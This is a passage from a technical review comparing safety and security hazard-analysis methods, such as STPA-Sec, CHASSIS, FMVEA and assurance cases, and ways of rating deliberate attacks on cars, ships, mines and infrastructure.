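The remote car's tree at the start of this section covers a car that does not brake for a person. It will never include an attacker who jams the link to make the car brake while another vehicle is close behind. The monitor works correctly in that attack, so the analyst needs a second tree with "the car brakes without a reason" at the top. Even within a tree, the method discourages treating a working safeguard as a cause of harm. An analyst would need a NOT gate to show that harm follows when a safeguard does not fail. Steiner avoids NOT gates because they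 complicate the calculations and allow a working part to contribute to a failure, which engineers find counterintuitive. However, an attacker can use a working part to cause harm.

The team has to look for the second event in Steiner's first step, the FMEA or HAZOP, before there is a tree to extend. A team that considers attackers only in the third step will not find that event. Researchers disagree about whether considering attackers earlier reveals new hazards or only more causes.

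## Does it matter whether the harm was intended?

In Steiner's method, the analyst adds attackers after choosing the unwanted event. In *Systems thinking for safety and security*, Young and Leveson (2013) introduced a method in which the analyst deliberately adds them even later. They argue that security specialists and safety engineers share the task of preventing losses, so security analysis should concentrate less on threats and more on the system structure that lets a threat succeed.

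STPA-Sec extends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed for accidents. STPA treats an accident as a loss of control, in which a controller failed to keep the system within certain limits, such as a minimum distance between two aircraft. The controller may be a program, a driver or a manager. An attacker who feeds it false information can cause the same loss of control as a faulty sensor. In *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Leveson (2020) concludes that intentionality "is not very important when analyzing safety and security", because a chemical plant explosion does the same damage whether or not someone intended it.

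### One control loop, step by step

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the analysis into four steps. The remotely driven car's link monitor, which brakes the car when the radio link drops, is simple enough to illustrate all four.

The team starts by agreeing on the losses it wants to prevent. These can include lost money or a failed mission as well as injuries. Two are enough for the car:

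- L-1: A person suffers injury or death.
- L-2: The car or other property suffers damage.

Still in step one, the team lists the hazards, which Leveson and Thomas define as system states that will lead to a loss in the worst-case environment. A hazard has to describe the whole system, so "brake failure" does not qualify. They advise keeping the list to about seven to ten. The example needs two:

- H-1: The car is moving and nothing will make it brake (L-1, L-2).
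- H-2: The car brakes too hard for the traffic behind it (L-1, L-2).

Reversing each hazard gives a constraint that the design has to enforce. For H-2, the car must never brake too hard for the traffic behind it.

Step two is a diagram of who controls what, called the control structure. Commands point down and feedback points up. A full diagram for the car would include the operator and the company that employs the operator, but the monitor's own loop is short:

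- Controller: the link monitor
- Control action: the braking command
- Controlled process: the car's motion
- Feedback and other inputs: the car's speed and the "link alive" signal from the radio unit

A controller also has a process model, the information about the world that it uses to make decisions. The only important item in the monitor's process model is whether the link is up or down. If that item is wrong, the monitor can do exactly what its programmers specified and still cause an accident.

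In step three, the team looks for four kinds of unsafe control action. For each one it finds, the team has to state the context that makes the action unsafe, since no designer would include a command that was always dangerous.

| Kind | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The monitor does not command braking when the link drops | H-1 |
| Given | The monitor commands firm braking while another vehicle follows closely | H-2 |
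| Too early, too late or out of order | The monitor commands braking several seconds after the link drops | H-1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The monitor releases the brakes before the car has stopped, with the link still down | H-1 |

The table already shows a design problem. If the link drops while another vehicle is close behind, braking firmly and not braking are both unsafe. Adjusting the monitor cannot solve this. The car needs another option, such as slowing down gently while staying in its lane. Steiner's fault tree for a car that does not brake could never include braking at the wrong moment, but an STPA analyst finds that event by filling in the second row, before considering an attacker.

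In step four, the team writes scenarios that explain why each unsafe control action might occur, or why a correct command might have no effect. Deliberate acts enter the analysis only here. Leveson writes that "nothing additional is needed to handle security until the end of the process", and Leveson and Thomas state that steps two and three are the same for safety, security and privacy. The analyst now goes through the scenarios and asks how an adversary could inject, fake, alter, intercept or disclose the information in them:

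| Scenario | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor does not command braking because its process model shows the link as up | A crashed radio unit keeps repeating its last "link alive" message | A technician's hidden device imitates the radio unit |
| The monitor commands braking too late | A software fault overloads the car's internal network | Someone floods the network |
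| The monitor commands firm braking with a vehicle close behind | The car enters a tunnel | Someone jams the link at that moment |
| The monitor commands braking but the brakes do not respond | A mechanic left them in a workshop mode | An attacker sends the command that switches them to that mode |

The last row is based on Leveson's example of an airliner's wheel brakes. In that example, the automatic brakes have no effect after landing because an earlier command switched the system to an alternate mode. The security version differs only in that an adversary injected the command.

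### The case for leaving attackers until last

The extended system definition needed lists of hostile people, which could be extended indefinitely. A team using STPA-Sec can finish three of the four steps without deciding whether the attacker might be a bored teenager or a foreign intelligence service. A safeguard that keeps the system out of a hazardous state may also protect it from attackers the team did not anticipate. Leveson gives the example of a mechanical limiter on a centrifuge, which would prevent excessive speed whether an operator made a mistake or, as with Stuxnet, someone attacked the controls. Yu et al. (2021), in *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, compare this approach to reinforcing a castle's walls without caring who the enemy is. They classify most established security methods, including FMVEA, as threat-oriented,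 and consider such methods efficient against known threats but think they may miss new kinds, particularly in a new type of system.

STPA also covers accidents in which nothing failed. Leveson and Thomas describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the descent engines on landing. Sensors in the lander's legs gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but the software requirements did not mention them. The software treated the signals as a touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

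In another of their examples, a car rental company in Washington State had installed an anti-theft system that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. When customers took the cars on a ferry and turned off the engines, the ferry's movement caused every car to disable itself. The ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. An FMEA of the anti-theft system might have listed a broken motion sensor, but this sensor was working. The pumps at Maroochy and the Jeep's brake maintenance function were also working when someone misused them. An STPA analyst could record all of these as commands given in the wrong context.

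Another advantage is that the method finds unsafe control actions without relying on probabilities. In a fault tree, an independent backup can make a combination of events look too improbable to matter. Leveson and Thomas do not let a team drop an unsafe control action because a backup exists, since in the worst case the backup will not work. They wrote this rule, too, with accidents in mind, but it also applies when an attacker disables the backup first.

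Intent may also be impossible to establish in time to act. Staff at the smaller Polish heating plant mistook an attack for a contractor's error, but they had to restore the controllers either way. A response plan that started with finding out who was responsible would have been of little use to them.

Engineers now use STPA widely. *RL-STPA* (2026) applies it even to control programs that learn by trial and error, and *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) lists software that supports STPA or STPA-Sec in transport, the chemical industry and aviation. Leveson writes that the approach has proved superior to traditional methods in all of about a hundred comparisons. The chapter does not describe those comparisons, and a perfect record reported by the method's own developer is hard to take at face value. The arguments above do not depend on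 this claim.

### Trouble in step four

Analysts have to identify everything specific to an attack in the fourth step, which they find difficult even for accidents. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal way to write scenarios. Its stated aims include helping new practitioners "who may get stuck" and giving reviewers a way to find gaps. Thomas also co-wrote the handbook, which was published seven years earlier.

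Schmittner, who had helped develop FMVEA, tried STPA-Sec with two colleagues on the battery management system of a hybrid car. According to Yu et al., the three reported in 2016 that the method gave too little guidance for finding scenarios that someone causes deliberately, left out data exchange not directly connected to the control process, and did not cover properties such as confidentiality. Yu et al. illustrate the problem with software updates for a car. An STPA-Sec analyst would consider whether the car might accept an illegitimate request or lose a valid response. But nothing in the control diagram would lead the analyst to consider someone who only reads the data in transit, because reading it changes neither the request nor the response.

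Part of this objection does not apply to hazard analysis. Reading data injures nobody, so a team that wants to prevent injuries can reasonably leave most privacy problems to others. But stolen information can help someone cause an injury, as the remote car's video would help a person with a jammer.

Howard and colleagues, in *A formal methodology, based on STPA and leveraging Event-B*, met the same difficulty when they adapted STPA for critical infrastructure. They had expected the analysis of causes to reveal most security problems, as Leveson's argument implies. In their trials, safety problems dominated, and security problems without a direct safety effect did not come up easily. Their example is an attacker who learns the contents of a controller's process model, which may do no harm by itself but helps the attacker prepare. They attribute the weakness to STPA's accident model, which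 is not built around a motivated adversary, and add a separate step to model adversaries explicitly. The added step gives up some of the simplicity that made STPA-Sec attractive.

Yu et al. instead redraw the diagram to follow data through the system rather than commands. They tried both versions on a digital car key and found that theirs identified information problems more directly. They present it as an addition to the STPA family because the original is better suited to security problems that affect safety.

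### Adding the cables and computers

A control diagram also deliberately leaves out the equipment that carries the signals. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to label an arrow with its function, such as "power on/off", rather than the button or network that transmits it, because the physical medium is irrelevant at that stage. Early in a project, the medium may not be known yet.

The medium matters a great deal to an attacker, and Friedberg and colleagues developed STPA-SafeSec in 2017 to account for this. According to Yu et al., the method combines STPA and STPA-Sec, adds security constraints, and maps the abstract control structure to real components. The analyst therefore works with two layers, one showing who controls what and the other showing the devices and networks that carry out that control.

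In the remote car's control diagram, "link alive" and the braking command are separate arrows. Suppose the component layer shows that both travel over the same internal network. A single hidden device could then fake the "link alive" signal and block the braking command, so two scenarios that looked independent would have a common cause. The component layer would also show other devices on the network, such as a music system with phone pairing, which the control diagram might omit because it controls nothing that matters for safety.

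A careful analyst could find all this in ordinary STPA, because Leveson and Thomas include specific sensors and actuators in their scenarios. The component layer turns the search into a routine step, which should help a team with little experience of attacks. However, the team can map only components it has already chosen, so this layer has to wait for a design and be revised whenever the design changes, whereas STPA can start from a rough concept.

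### Intent and the odds

Blokland and Reniers raise a different objection in another chapter of the 2020 book that contains Leveson's. They argue that safety management can rely on statistics because the same unintended events keep happening in different places, but that past frequencies are a poor guide to intentional harm because people whose objectives conflict with the system's keep inventing new tactics. They conclude that intent changes the nature of the uncertainty and calls for other tools, such as game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what an opponent does.

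Wipf, in the same book, applies game theory to rescue helicopters that fly in poor visibility and depend entirely on satellite navigation. A typical flight spends 45 minutes en route at a height of about 2,000 metres and 30 seconds landing, at about 20 metres. Take-off, departure and approach add a little over ten minutes, so landing takes up less than 1% of the flight.

Someone with a jammer on the ground can wait for the landing. They also need far less power then, because the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. At 20 metres, the same transmitter reaches the helicopter more strongly than at 2,000 metres by a factor of

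$$\left(\frac{2000}{20}\right)^2 = 10{,}000$$

Jamming does not change the hazard, which is a helicopter close to the ground in cloud without a known position. An STPA analyst would have listed that hazard without thinking of jammers. But knowing about the jammer changes what a designer should do. A second satellite receiver protects the crew if one receiver breaks, but it does little against jamming, which would affect both. Wipf's options for the crew are to monitor the radio signals, make the antenna less sensitive to transmissions from the attacker's direction, and shorten the time the helicopter is exposed.

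### An assurance case for a coffee cup

In 2018, the McMaster Centre for Software Certification in Canada built a joint safety and security argument for wireless software updates in cars. Its researchers later began to doubt whether safety and security should have equal places in such an argument, because a malicious act can bypass the safeguards that make a system safe. *Using Assurance Cases to Prevent Malicious Behaviour from Targeting Safety Vulnerabilities* (Bandur, Lawford and colleagues, 2023) starts from safety alone and then looks for what a malicious act would break.

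An assurance case is a written argument that a system has some property, such as being safe. It is structured as a tree, with the main claim at the top. The claims below it are meant to establish it together, and evidence such as test results supports the lowest claims. It also lists its assumptions, so that a reviewer can challenge them. ISO 26262 requires such a case for the safety of car electronics.

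The example is a fast-food coffee cup, chosen to show that the method covers all malicious acts, not only cyberattacks. The main claim is that the cup is safe in its intended environment and uses. Four claims support it: the requirements are right, the design meets them, production preserves the cup's safety, and storage keeps damaged cups from reaching customers. The case assumes that the coffee may be as hot as 80 to 100 °C and, to keep the focus on burns, that the cup has no toxic material built into it.

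Bandur and colleagues go through the finished case from the top and mark whatever stops being true if someone means harm. The assumption about toxic material gets a mark immediately. So do all four claims that support safe storage. They then follow one of these, that the cups are safe before a restaurant starts using them, and repair the claims below it:

| Original claim | What someone could do | Repaired claim |
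|---|---|---|
| Moisture, pressure and toxic substances do not harm the stored cups | Open a package and poison the cups | Packages are in a restricted, monitored area where neither accidents nor malicious acts can harm the cups, and only vetted people have access |
| Each package displays storage instructions | Remove or change the instructions | Nobody can remove or change them without leaving a noticeable trace |
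| Staff check the storage weekly and record the result | Skip the check or falsify the record | At least two people check for damage and tampering, and a permanent record names them |

The original claims all depend on people doing the right thing. It is fair to assume this of careless staff who have good instructions, but not of a poisoner.

The simplest repair was to add security claims next to the unchanged safety claims, but they rejected it because it duplicates parts of the argument and makes conflicts between safety and security harder to see. They then noticed that the safety claims were about cups while the security claims were about packages of cups. After rewriting all the claims in terms of packages, they could merge most of them.

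The same marking would work for the remote car. The team might assume in its safety case that the "link alive" signal stops whenever the link drops. That assumption holds for most of the failures a team would think of, but not for the technician's hidden device. Marking it would show the team where to add a check on the sender's identity.

Like STPA-Sec, this method does not require a list of attackers at the start. It does require a good assurance case, because reviewers cannot mark unwritten assumptions. Bandur and colleagues state that it is not a full security analysis, and they had not yet compared it with an approach that treats safety and security equally. They published repairs for one small part of an assurance case about a cup, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a case with thousands of claims.

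### The same hazards, but not the same safeguards

Bandur and colleagues only partly accept that malicious behaviour is the same as accidental behaviour. They "believe there is a real difference" and give the cup's lid as an example. A designer can build a lid that prevents a spill when someone knocks the cup over. But someone who wants the next customer to get burnt can damage the lid's mechanism in a way the customer will not notice.

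The spill is the same hazard in both cases, and a failure-only analysis would have found it. Bandur and colleagues use STPA as the hazard analysis in their own model argument that a team has identified all hazards. Poison is no exception, because the original safety case covered toxic substances that might reach the cups in storage. It left out only toxic material built into the cup, on the assumption that there was none. Under Leveson's definition, a hazard belongs on the list whatever its cause, so a cup made with toxic material belongs there too.

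The disagreement is over which safeguards are sufficient. Leveson maintains that the most effective ones are the same for mistakes and for attacks. This is true of a mechanical limiter as long as the attacker can only send commands, because no command can change it, but not of the lid, which the attacker can touch.

The remote car could have some safeguards that work whatever the cause and others that work only against accidental faults. A mechanical limiter that keeps the car below 20 km/h leaves it with less than a sixth of the kinetic energy it would have at 50 km/h, whatever stopped it from braking. A second monitor that checks the same "link alive" signal helps if the first monitor breaks, but not if a hidden device fakes the signal. An analyst who ignored intent would credit both safeguards and so overestimate the protection the second monitor gives.

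STPA-Sec can deal with this if the team repeats the analysis. Leveson and Thomas describe STPA as iterative, so a team can add each new safeguard to the control structure and ask again how an adversary could interfere with it. If the team asks about adversaries only once, at the end, and stops after choosing safeguards, nobody examines those safeguards for attacks. The McMaster method avoids this problem because the safeguards are already in the argument when the marking starts. For example, if the remote car's team protects "link alive" with a cryptographic code, it still has to ask which technicians can read the key.

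## Does the extended analysis find new hazards or new causes?

If Leveson is right that attackers matter only at the end of the analysis, considering them should reveal new causes but no new hazards. Researchers who extend their analyses nevertheless often report "new hazards". They use the phrase for four different things, which the remotely driven car can illustrate:

| What is new | Example | What the team has to do |
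|---|---|---|
| A hazardous state that nobody had listed | Hundreds of the company's cars stand still across a town and block the way for ambulances | Add the hazard and find safeguards for it |
| A route into a listed state | A hidden device fakes "link alive", so the car drives on with nothing to make it brake | Check whether the existing safeguards cover this route |
| A combination of causes | Someone hides the device and also jams the link | Stop treating the causes as independent |
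| A higher rating for a listed hazard | Losing the brakes at a railway crossing moves from ASIL A to D, because an attacker can wait for a train | Develop the function more rigorously |

Strictly speaking, only the blocked streets are a new hazard. Including attacks in the analysis of Steiner's robot added 105 cut sets, but these were new routes and combinations leading to the same unwanted event. Tampering with an electronic accelerator raised a rating without adding a hazard.

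### The underground mine

Hänninen and colleagues claim to have found new hazardous states as well as new causes. They studied a set of vehicles, still under development, that together carry material through an underground mine. A person can drive some of the vehicles either from on board or from a control room above ground, over wired and wireless networks. Blasting leaves dust and gases in the tunnels, and remote driving lets the vehicles start work before people can safely go back in.

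The researchers began with a preliminary hazard analysis under IEC 62061, a safety standard for the control systems of machinery. Analysts typically examine each vehicle in isolation and do not consider attackers. The researchers then extended the system definition and repeated the analysis to include both intentional and accidental misuse. They report that they "quite easily" found new hazards and more ways the system could enter a hazardous state. They assigned safety integrity levels to the new entries under the same standard and chose safeguards from both safety and security practice.

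Without a published list or count, readers cannot tell how many of these hazards were new states. The researchers advise companies to record whether each hazard came from the safety view, the security view or the extended analysis. The same record from their own project would have largely settled the question.

Besides considering attackers, the second analysis defined the system more broadly than the first and included accidental misuse. For example, an analysis of one vehicle could miss the hazard of two vehicles meeting in a narrow tunnel, even if no one in the mine intended harm.

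They explain the gap by saying that the root causes were not failures, which accounts for a missed cause better than a missed hazard. If the first list already included a vehicle driving into a tunnel where people are working, an intruder at the operator's desk would be a new cause of that hazard. Overlooking that cause could have made the analysts miss the hazard itself only if they had built their list by starting from causes.

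### Would a complete list already contain the hazard?

Every claim that the extended analysis finds a new hazard is open to a logical objection. If a hazard is defined as a state, regardless of its cause, then a complete list of hazards already includes every hazardous state an attacker could bring about.

In *Exploring the Modeling of Attack Strategies for STPA*, Altawairqi and Maarek (2019) analyze an attack on a German steel mill. The attackers used a phishing email to get into the mill's network, then caused components to fail, which made it impossible to stop the blast furnace. Altawairqi and Maarek list three hazards without mentioning an attacker: the furnace overheats, it cannot produce steel, or it injures people. They then identify unsafe control actions, such as the computer letting in hot air while the cooling pump is off, and treat the attacker's strategies separately, as ways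 to cause those actions. This supports the objection, although they chose the mill because of the attack and wrote the list afterward, and an overheated furnace is an easy hazard to think of.

A hazard can look new only because of its wording. Lee and Madnick (2021), in *Cybersafety Approach to Cybersecurity Analysis and Mitigation for Mobility-as-a-Service*, analysed a fleet of driverless taxis. They adopt Leveson's definition of a hazard as a system state, but one of their four hazards is "Adversaries take over control of safety-critical functions". An analysis that considers only failures could not list this hazard, because it names an attacker. If the hazard were reworded as "the car obeys commands that its control system did not authorise", it could also result from a test command that someone sent to the wrong car.

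The objection depends on the list of hazards being complete. One common reason a list is incomplete is that the boundary of the analysis is too narrow. A team that analyses one remote car will not list hundreds of cars blocking a town, but a team that analyses the whole fleet could find that hazard without thinking of attackers, since an ordinary network outage might also stop all the cars.

The team may also have derived its hazards by working up from failure modes. It would then consider what happens when the link monitor fails, but might miss the case where a working monitor brakes the vehicle with another close behind. This matters because sophisticated attacks often rely on apparently legitimate commands, as *Identifying safety-critical attacks targeting cyber-physical systems* points out.

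In both cases the team could have found the missing hazard in other ways. Thinking about attackers may still prompt the team to look for the hazard, but only trials with real teams can show how often that happens.

### CHASSIS at two air-traffic suppliers

CHASSIS (Combined Harm Assessment of Safety and Security for Information Systems) makes such a comparison fairly easy, because a team goes through the method once for accidents and once for attacks. The team first describes what people do with the system, for example "transmit a radio message". It applies HAZOP guidewords to each use to find misuse cases, which are ways the use could go wrong or someone could abuse it. It then draws the chosen misuse cases as sequences of messages between people and components, fills in a HAZOP table and writes requirements.

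The developers of CHASSIS tried it at two suppliers of air-traffic equipment and published the results in *Combined Assessment of Software Safety and Security Requirements*. In an addendum, Raspotnig, Karpati and Opdahl describe the sessions in enough detail for a reader to tell new hazards from new causes. Two people took part at the radio supplier and three at the airport-light supplier, all with at least ten years in the IT industry.

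| System | Pass | Guidewords | Misuse cases | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | Safety | "No" | Communication failure; double transmission; interference | 64 |
| Radio | Security | "Other" | Someone imitates the air-traffic controller; someone regularly causes double transmissions; an insider blocks normal communication | 35 |
| Runway lights | Safety | "No", "late" | Lights do not adjust; lights adjust too late | 66 |
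| Runway lights | Security | "Other" | An insider controls the lights from a substation; an insider controls them through the airport network | 34 |

A double transmission occurs when a pilot and an air-traffic controller transmit at the same moment on a channel that can carry only one of them, and neither notices that the other has heard nothing. In the security analysis, the same event reappeared as one that an attacker could cause repeatedly. This attack and an insider blocking communication are new causes of hazards that were already listed.

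The safety pass considered lost messages but not messages from someone imitating the controller, so the imitation is a new state for the radio system. But the team's HAZOP table describes the hazard of a double transmission at a higher level, as two aircraft on a collision course or one flying towards an obstacle. A false instruction could lead to the same hazard. Whether the security pass found a new hazard therefore depends on whether hazards are defined at the level of the radio system or the aircraft.

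Similarly, in the safety pass the runway lights failed to change or changed late, while in the security pass an insider could switch them off during a landing. The participants considered the last ten seconds before touchdown the most critical. They were unsure whether to draw the final step in black, for normal behaviour, or in red, for harm, because the system is allowed to turn its lights off. They also discussed an attack on both the landing system and the lights, which would be a new combination.

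Both states that the safety passes missed could also arise without an attack. A pilot can act on an instruction meant for an aircraft with a similar call sign, and a fault can switch off the lights. The safety teams might have listed both if they had used the guideword "other", which the runway team discussed but didn't use. The security pass also came second, after the participants had learned the technique and agreed on how the system worked. Raspotnig and colleagues note that the participants reused their safety findings in the security pass. The trial shows that a second pass with attackers in mind can add to a list of hazards in about half an hour, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from considering attackers.

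### Methods compared on the same system

Other researchers have compared whole methods with each other. Raspotnig and Opdahl (2013) looked at techniques from both fields in *Comparing risk identification techniques for safety and security requirements*. Schmittner, Ma and colleagues (2015) then compared two combined methods on a car's electronics in *A Case Study of FMVEA and CHASSIS*. Torkildson, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat*, list the criteria of the 2015 comparison: level of abstraction, comparability of repeated analyses, reusability, scope, suitability for rating risks and adaptability. The list does not include the number of hazards found. The 2015 comparison found that a new group of experts could change the result of a CHASSIS analysis, whereas FMVEA depends less on who carries it out.

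Torkildson and colleagues applied FMVEA, then STPA with STPA-Sec, and then CHASSIS to a three-metre model of a cargo ship, which an operator still controlled remotely at the time. Excluding the mitigation steps, the analyses took 55, 82 and 67.5 hours respectively. The researchers conclude that CHASSIS and the combination of STPA and STPA-Sec can help analysts find more hazards than FMVEA, but they give examples rather than counts.

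In the examples, the three methods show different strengths. FMVEA mostly found problems with single components, such as a lost connection. STPA found that someone could set a route and launch position when the dock had withheld permission because other ships were leaving. CHASSIS found that an operator could start work before completing the safety and security procedures, while delays made commands arrive too late. Acting without the dock's permission and skipping procedures are hazardous even without an attacker, so the choice of method can matter more than whether the analysis includes malice.

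The comparison was also uneven. The FMVEA covered mainly the on-board computer, while the STPA covered control of the whole vessel. The researchers did the FMVEA first, so they knew the boat better by the time they used the other methods. They acknowledge that their list of hazards may be incomplete, but argue that the main differences between the methods would remain.

*A Comparative Study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E Method* (Carreras Guzman, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used two independent teams to analyse a conceptual autonomous ship, which is fairer than having one team use both methods in turn. One team used an extended form of STPA, and the other used UFoI-E, which looks for uncontrolled flows of information and energy. According to DTU RiskLab's *Comparison of risk assessment methods for Cyber-Physical systems*, the two methods took similar effort, but their relative completeness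 varied with the scope. The study recommends combining them. The test was not fully independent, because DTU RiskLab developed UFoI-E.

Lee and Madnick do give counts, but of requirements rather than hazards. They compared CHASSIS with cybersafety, their own method based on STPA, on wireless software updates for the driverless taxis:

| Requirements concerning | Cybersafety | CHASSIS |
|---|---|---|
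| Management | 7 | 2 |
| Organisation and operations | 14 | 7 |
| Vehicle design | 13 | 10 |
| The fleet's IT systems | 14 | 4 |
| Total | 48 | 23 |

Elsewhere they give the cybersafety total as 44. With either total, more than half of the lead comes from management, organisation and operations or from IT, and the methods' counts for the vehicle itself are nearly equal. A longer list is also not necessarily more complete, since only CHASSIS produced requirements about wrong or outdated updates caused by human error, an accidental cause that the longer list lacked.

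Lee and Madnick then checked their recommendations against the Jeep hack and concluded that those from cybersafety would probably have reduced the risk. One recommendation is to separate safety-critical networks from the others, and the absence of that separation was a well-known part of the Jeep case. The researchers discuss the hack in their introduction, so they almost certainly had it in mind when they analysed the taxis. A prediction made before an attack became public would be much better evidence.

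### How researchers validate these methods

In *Safety and Security Co-Analyses*, Lisova, Šljivo and Čaušević reviewed papers from 2012 to 2017 that analyse safety and security together. Their search returned 13,711 results, of which they kept 33. Counting the entries in their summary gives 15 papers validated by a case study, 12 by an example, 5 by a conceptual sketch and 1 by an empirical study. Only five of the 33 came from industry. The reviewers raise the concern that combined methods may not find hazards and vulnerabilities as well as separate methods do.

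Even the 15 case studies may be weaker evidence than the term suggests. *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024) notes that researchers widely use "case study" for worked examples, and reserves the term for validation in an industrial setting. Many researchers also reuse the same examples. Of the 14 modelling approaches surveyed by Kolb and colleagues, six have been applied to a pipeline or a locked door. Familiar examples make diagrams easier to compare, but they are a poor test of whether a method finds hazards, because the hazards in them are already well known.

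A proper test would measure how many hazards a method misses, but that requires a full list of hazards, which nobody has. Controlled experiments in security have the same difficulty. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) measured how many threats the participants reported and how many of those were correct, but not how many they overlooked. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) cites an experiment in which participants found more threats with attack trees than with misuse cases, but the difference was not statistically significant.

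Two independent teams at least allow a rough estimate, by a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards and the other finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all the hazards there are, the total is

$$\frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30$$

Together the teams found 25 hazards, so about five are missing. This estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. It will be too low if neither team considers attackers and some hazards can be found only by doing so.

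A further problem is that a second analysis usually finds more, whatever the method. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), researchers used ChatGPT for STPA. A single round produced new unsafe control actions but missed some that human analysts had found, while repeated rounds produced all of the human analysts' actions and more. Using different people can also add findings. *An experimental evaluation of bow-tie analysis for security* tested a diagram that puts the causes of an unwanted event on one side and its consequences on the other. Graduate students with no experience of security modelling collectively found most of the experts' threats and consequences, and some additional ones. A company that repeated a failure-only analysis with new people might therefore also report new hazards.

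*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) describes a way to separate these effects for another extension of STPA. One group would use the original method and another the extended one, and researchers would compare the unsafe control actions, the scenarios and the effort. Studies of effectiveness are difficult to carry out in practice, according to the paper. To test an extension that covers attackers, both groups would need the same system boundary, guidewords and time, and someone who did not know which group had written which list would have to sort the results into states, routes, combinations and ratings. Hänninen and colleagues could have run a small version of this study by giving a second team the extended system definition and telling it to assume that everyone in the mine was honest.

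## How can the risk of a deliberate act be rated?

Once a deliberate act is in the hazard table, the team has to decide how much effort to give it. Lisova and colleagues applied the ordinary automotive rating to one such act to see what would change.

### The electronic accelerator

An electronic accelerator replaces the cable between a car's pedal and its throttle with a control unit. When Lisova and colleagues consider only failures as causes, they rate unintended acceleration on a motorway ASIL B, because the driver can easily regain control.

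They then add an attacker who can load software into the car, either in a workshop or through an internet update:

| Rating | Failures only | With an attacker | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | S3 | "S3+" | One attack over the mobile network can affect many cars |
| Exposure | E4 | E4 | Already at the top of the scale |
| Controllability | C1 | Up to C3 | The attacker may disable the brakes first |
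| Sum | 8 | 10 | |
| Level | ASIL B | ASIL D | |
| Permitted failures per hour | $10^{-7}$ | $10^{-8}$ | |

ISO 26262 has no class S3+, so that rating adds nothing to the sum. The whole increase comes from controllability. If the attacker left the brakes alone, the sum would still be 8 and the level ASIL B, whether the attack affected one car or a hundred thousand. The scale doesn't account for the number of cars, which is one of the biggest differences between an attack and a failure.

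The last row also needs care. If a million cars are each driven for 400 hours a year, one failure in ten million hours means 40 unintended accelerations a year, and one in a hundred million means 4. An attacker with a doctored update could cause a million in an afternoon, however reliable the hardware is. Lisova and colleagues themselves write that a lower failure rate "does not help against malicious faults", and they would leave the failure rate to the ordinary safety analysis. They want ASIL D for its stricter development process, to which they would add security measures such as having specialists try to break in.

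Attacks are still rated on the safety standard's scale, partly to comply with the standard and partly so that all safety risks share one scale. But the scale leaves out how likely an attack is. Engineers can build to the target that the ASIL sets, so leaving out likelihood works for failures, but a company that makes an attack harder still cannot control how many people will try it.

### Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence

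The obvious remedy is to estimate the missing probability. Counter-terrorism analysts have argued about this for longer than car engineers have. The Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the US military academy, reviewed more than 60 works on terrorism risk and found that most define it by threat, vulnerability and consequence. In the version associated with the US Department of Homeland Security, the three are multiplied:

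$$\text{Risk} = P(\text{attack}) \times P(\text{success if attacked}) \times \text{consequence}$$

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticised this formula in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008). *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives a numerical example. An attacker has the resources for only one of two plans, such as attacks on two different ports. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended port. The defender can spend the whole budget on one port, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or split it between the two, which cuts the deaths at either port to 200,000.

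An attacker who only wants to succeed will choose B. The formula therefore gives B a risk of $1 \times 0.6 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 600{,}000$ deaths and A a risk of zero, and the defender spends everything on B. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 40% chance that it would not, and the attacker then switches to A. The expected deaths depend on what the attacker can check:

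| What the attacker can check | Whole budget on B | Budget split |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Plan B | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Both plans (choosing A if both would work) | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Following the formula is right in the first row and wrong in the other two. Since the defender does not know which row applies, Brown and Cox recommend the defence whose worst case is least bad, which here means splitting the budget.

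Their numbers also do not support their conclusion that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans and gives up if neither would work. The chance of an attack falls from 100% to 72%, but every attack then succeeds, whereas an attacker who could check nothing would succeed only 60% of the time.

They also object that a patient attacker waits until success is likely, so the middle term depends on the attacker's patience as well as on the defences. In an invented example, one depot's gate stands open on half of all nights, and an intruder comes on half of all nights. Multiplying gives a break-in on 25% of nights. At a second depot, an intruder comes on 60% of nights and gets past a poor lock on 60% of those, which gives 36%. Multiplication therefore rates the second depot as the more likely to be broken into, but if the first depot's intruder comes only when the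 gate is open, the true figure there is 50%.

The formula gives the right answer when its middle term is taken to mean the probability of success if an attack occurs, which is 100% at the first depot. But an engineer who inspects the gate will instead estimate how often it is open. To get the right number, the engineer would have to know the intruder's habits.

The rating can also change what the attacker does. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who knows how the defender has ranked five possible attacks. If the attacker expects strong defences against the top two and little success from the bottom two, the middle one becomes the most likely. A different attacker might trust the defender's experts and choose whatever they ranked first. Whether the ranking is right therefore depends on how the attacker responds to it. This matters only if the attacker can see or guess the ranking, but an attacker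 who used to work for the defender may well have helped to write it.

### Why past attacks are a poor guide

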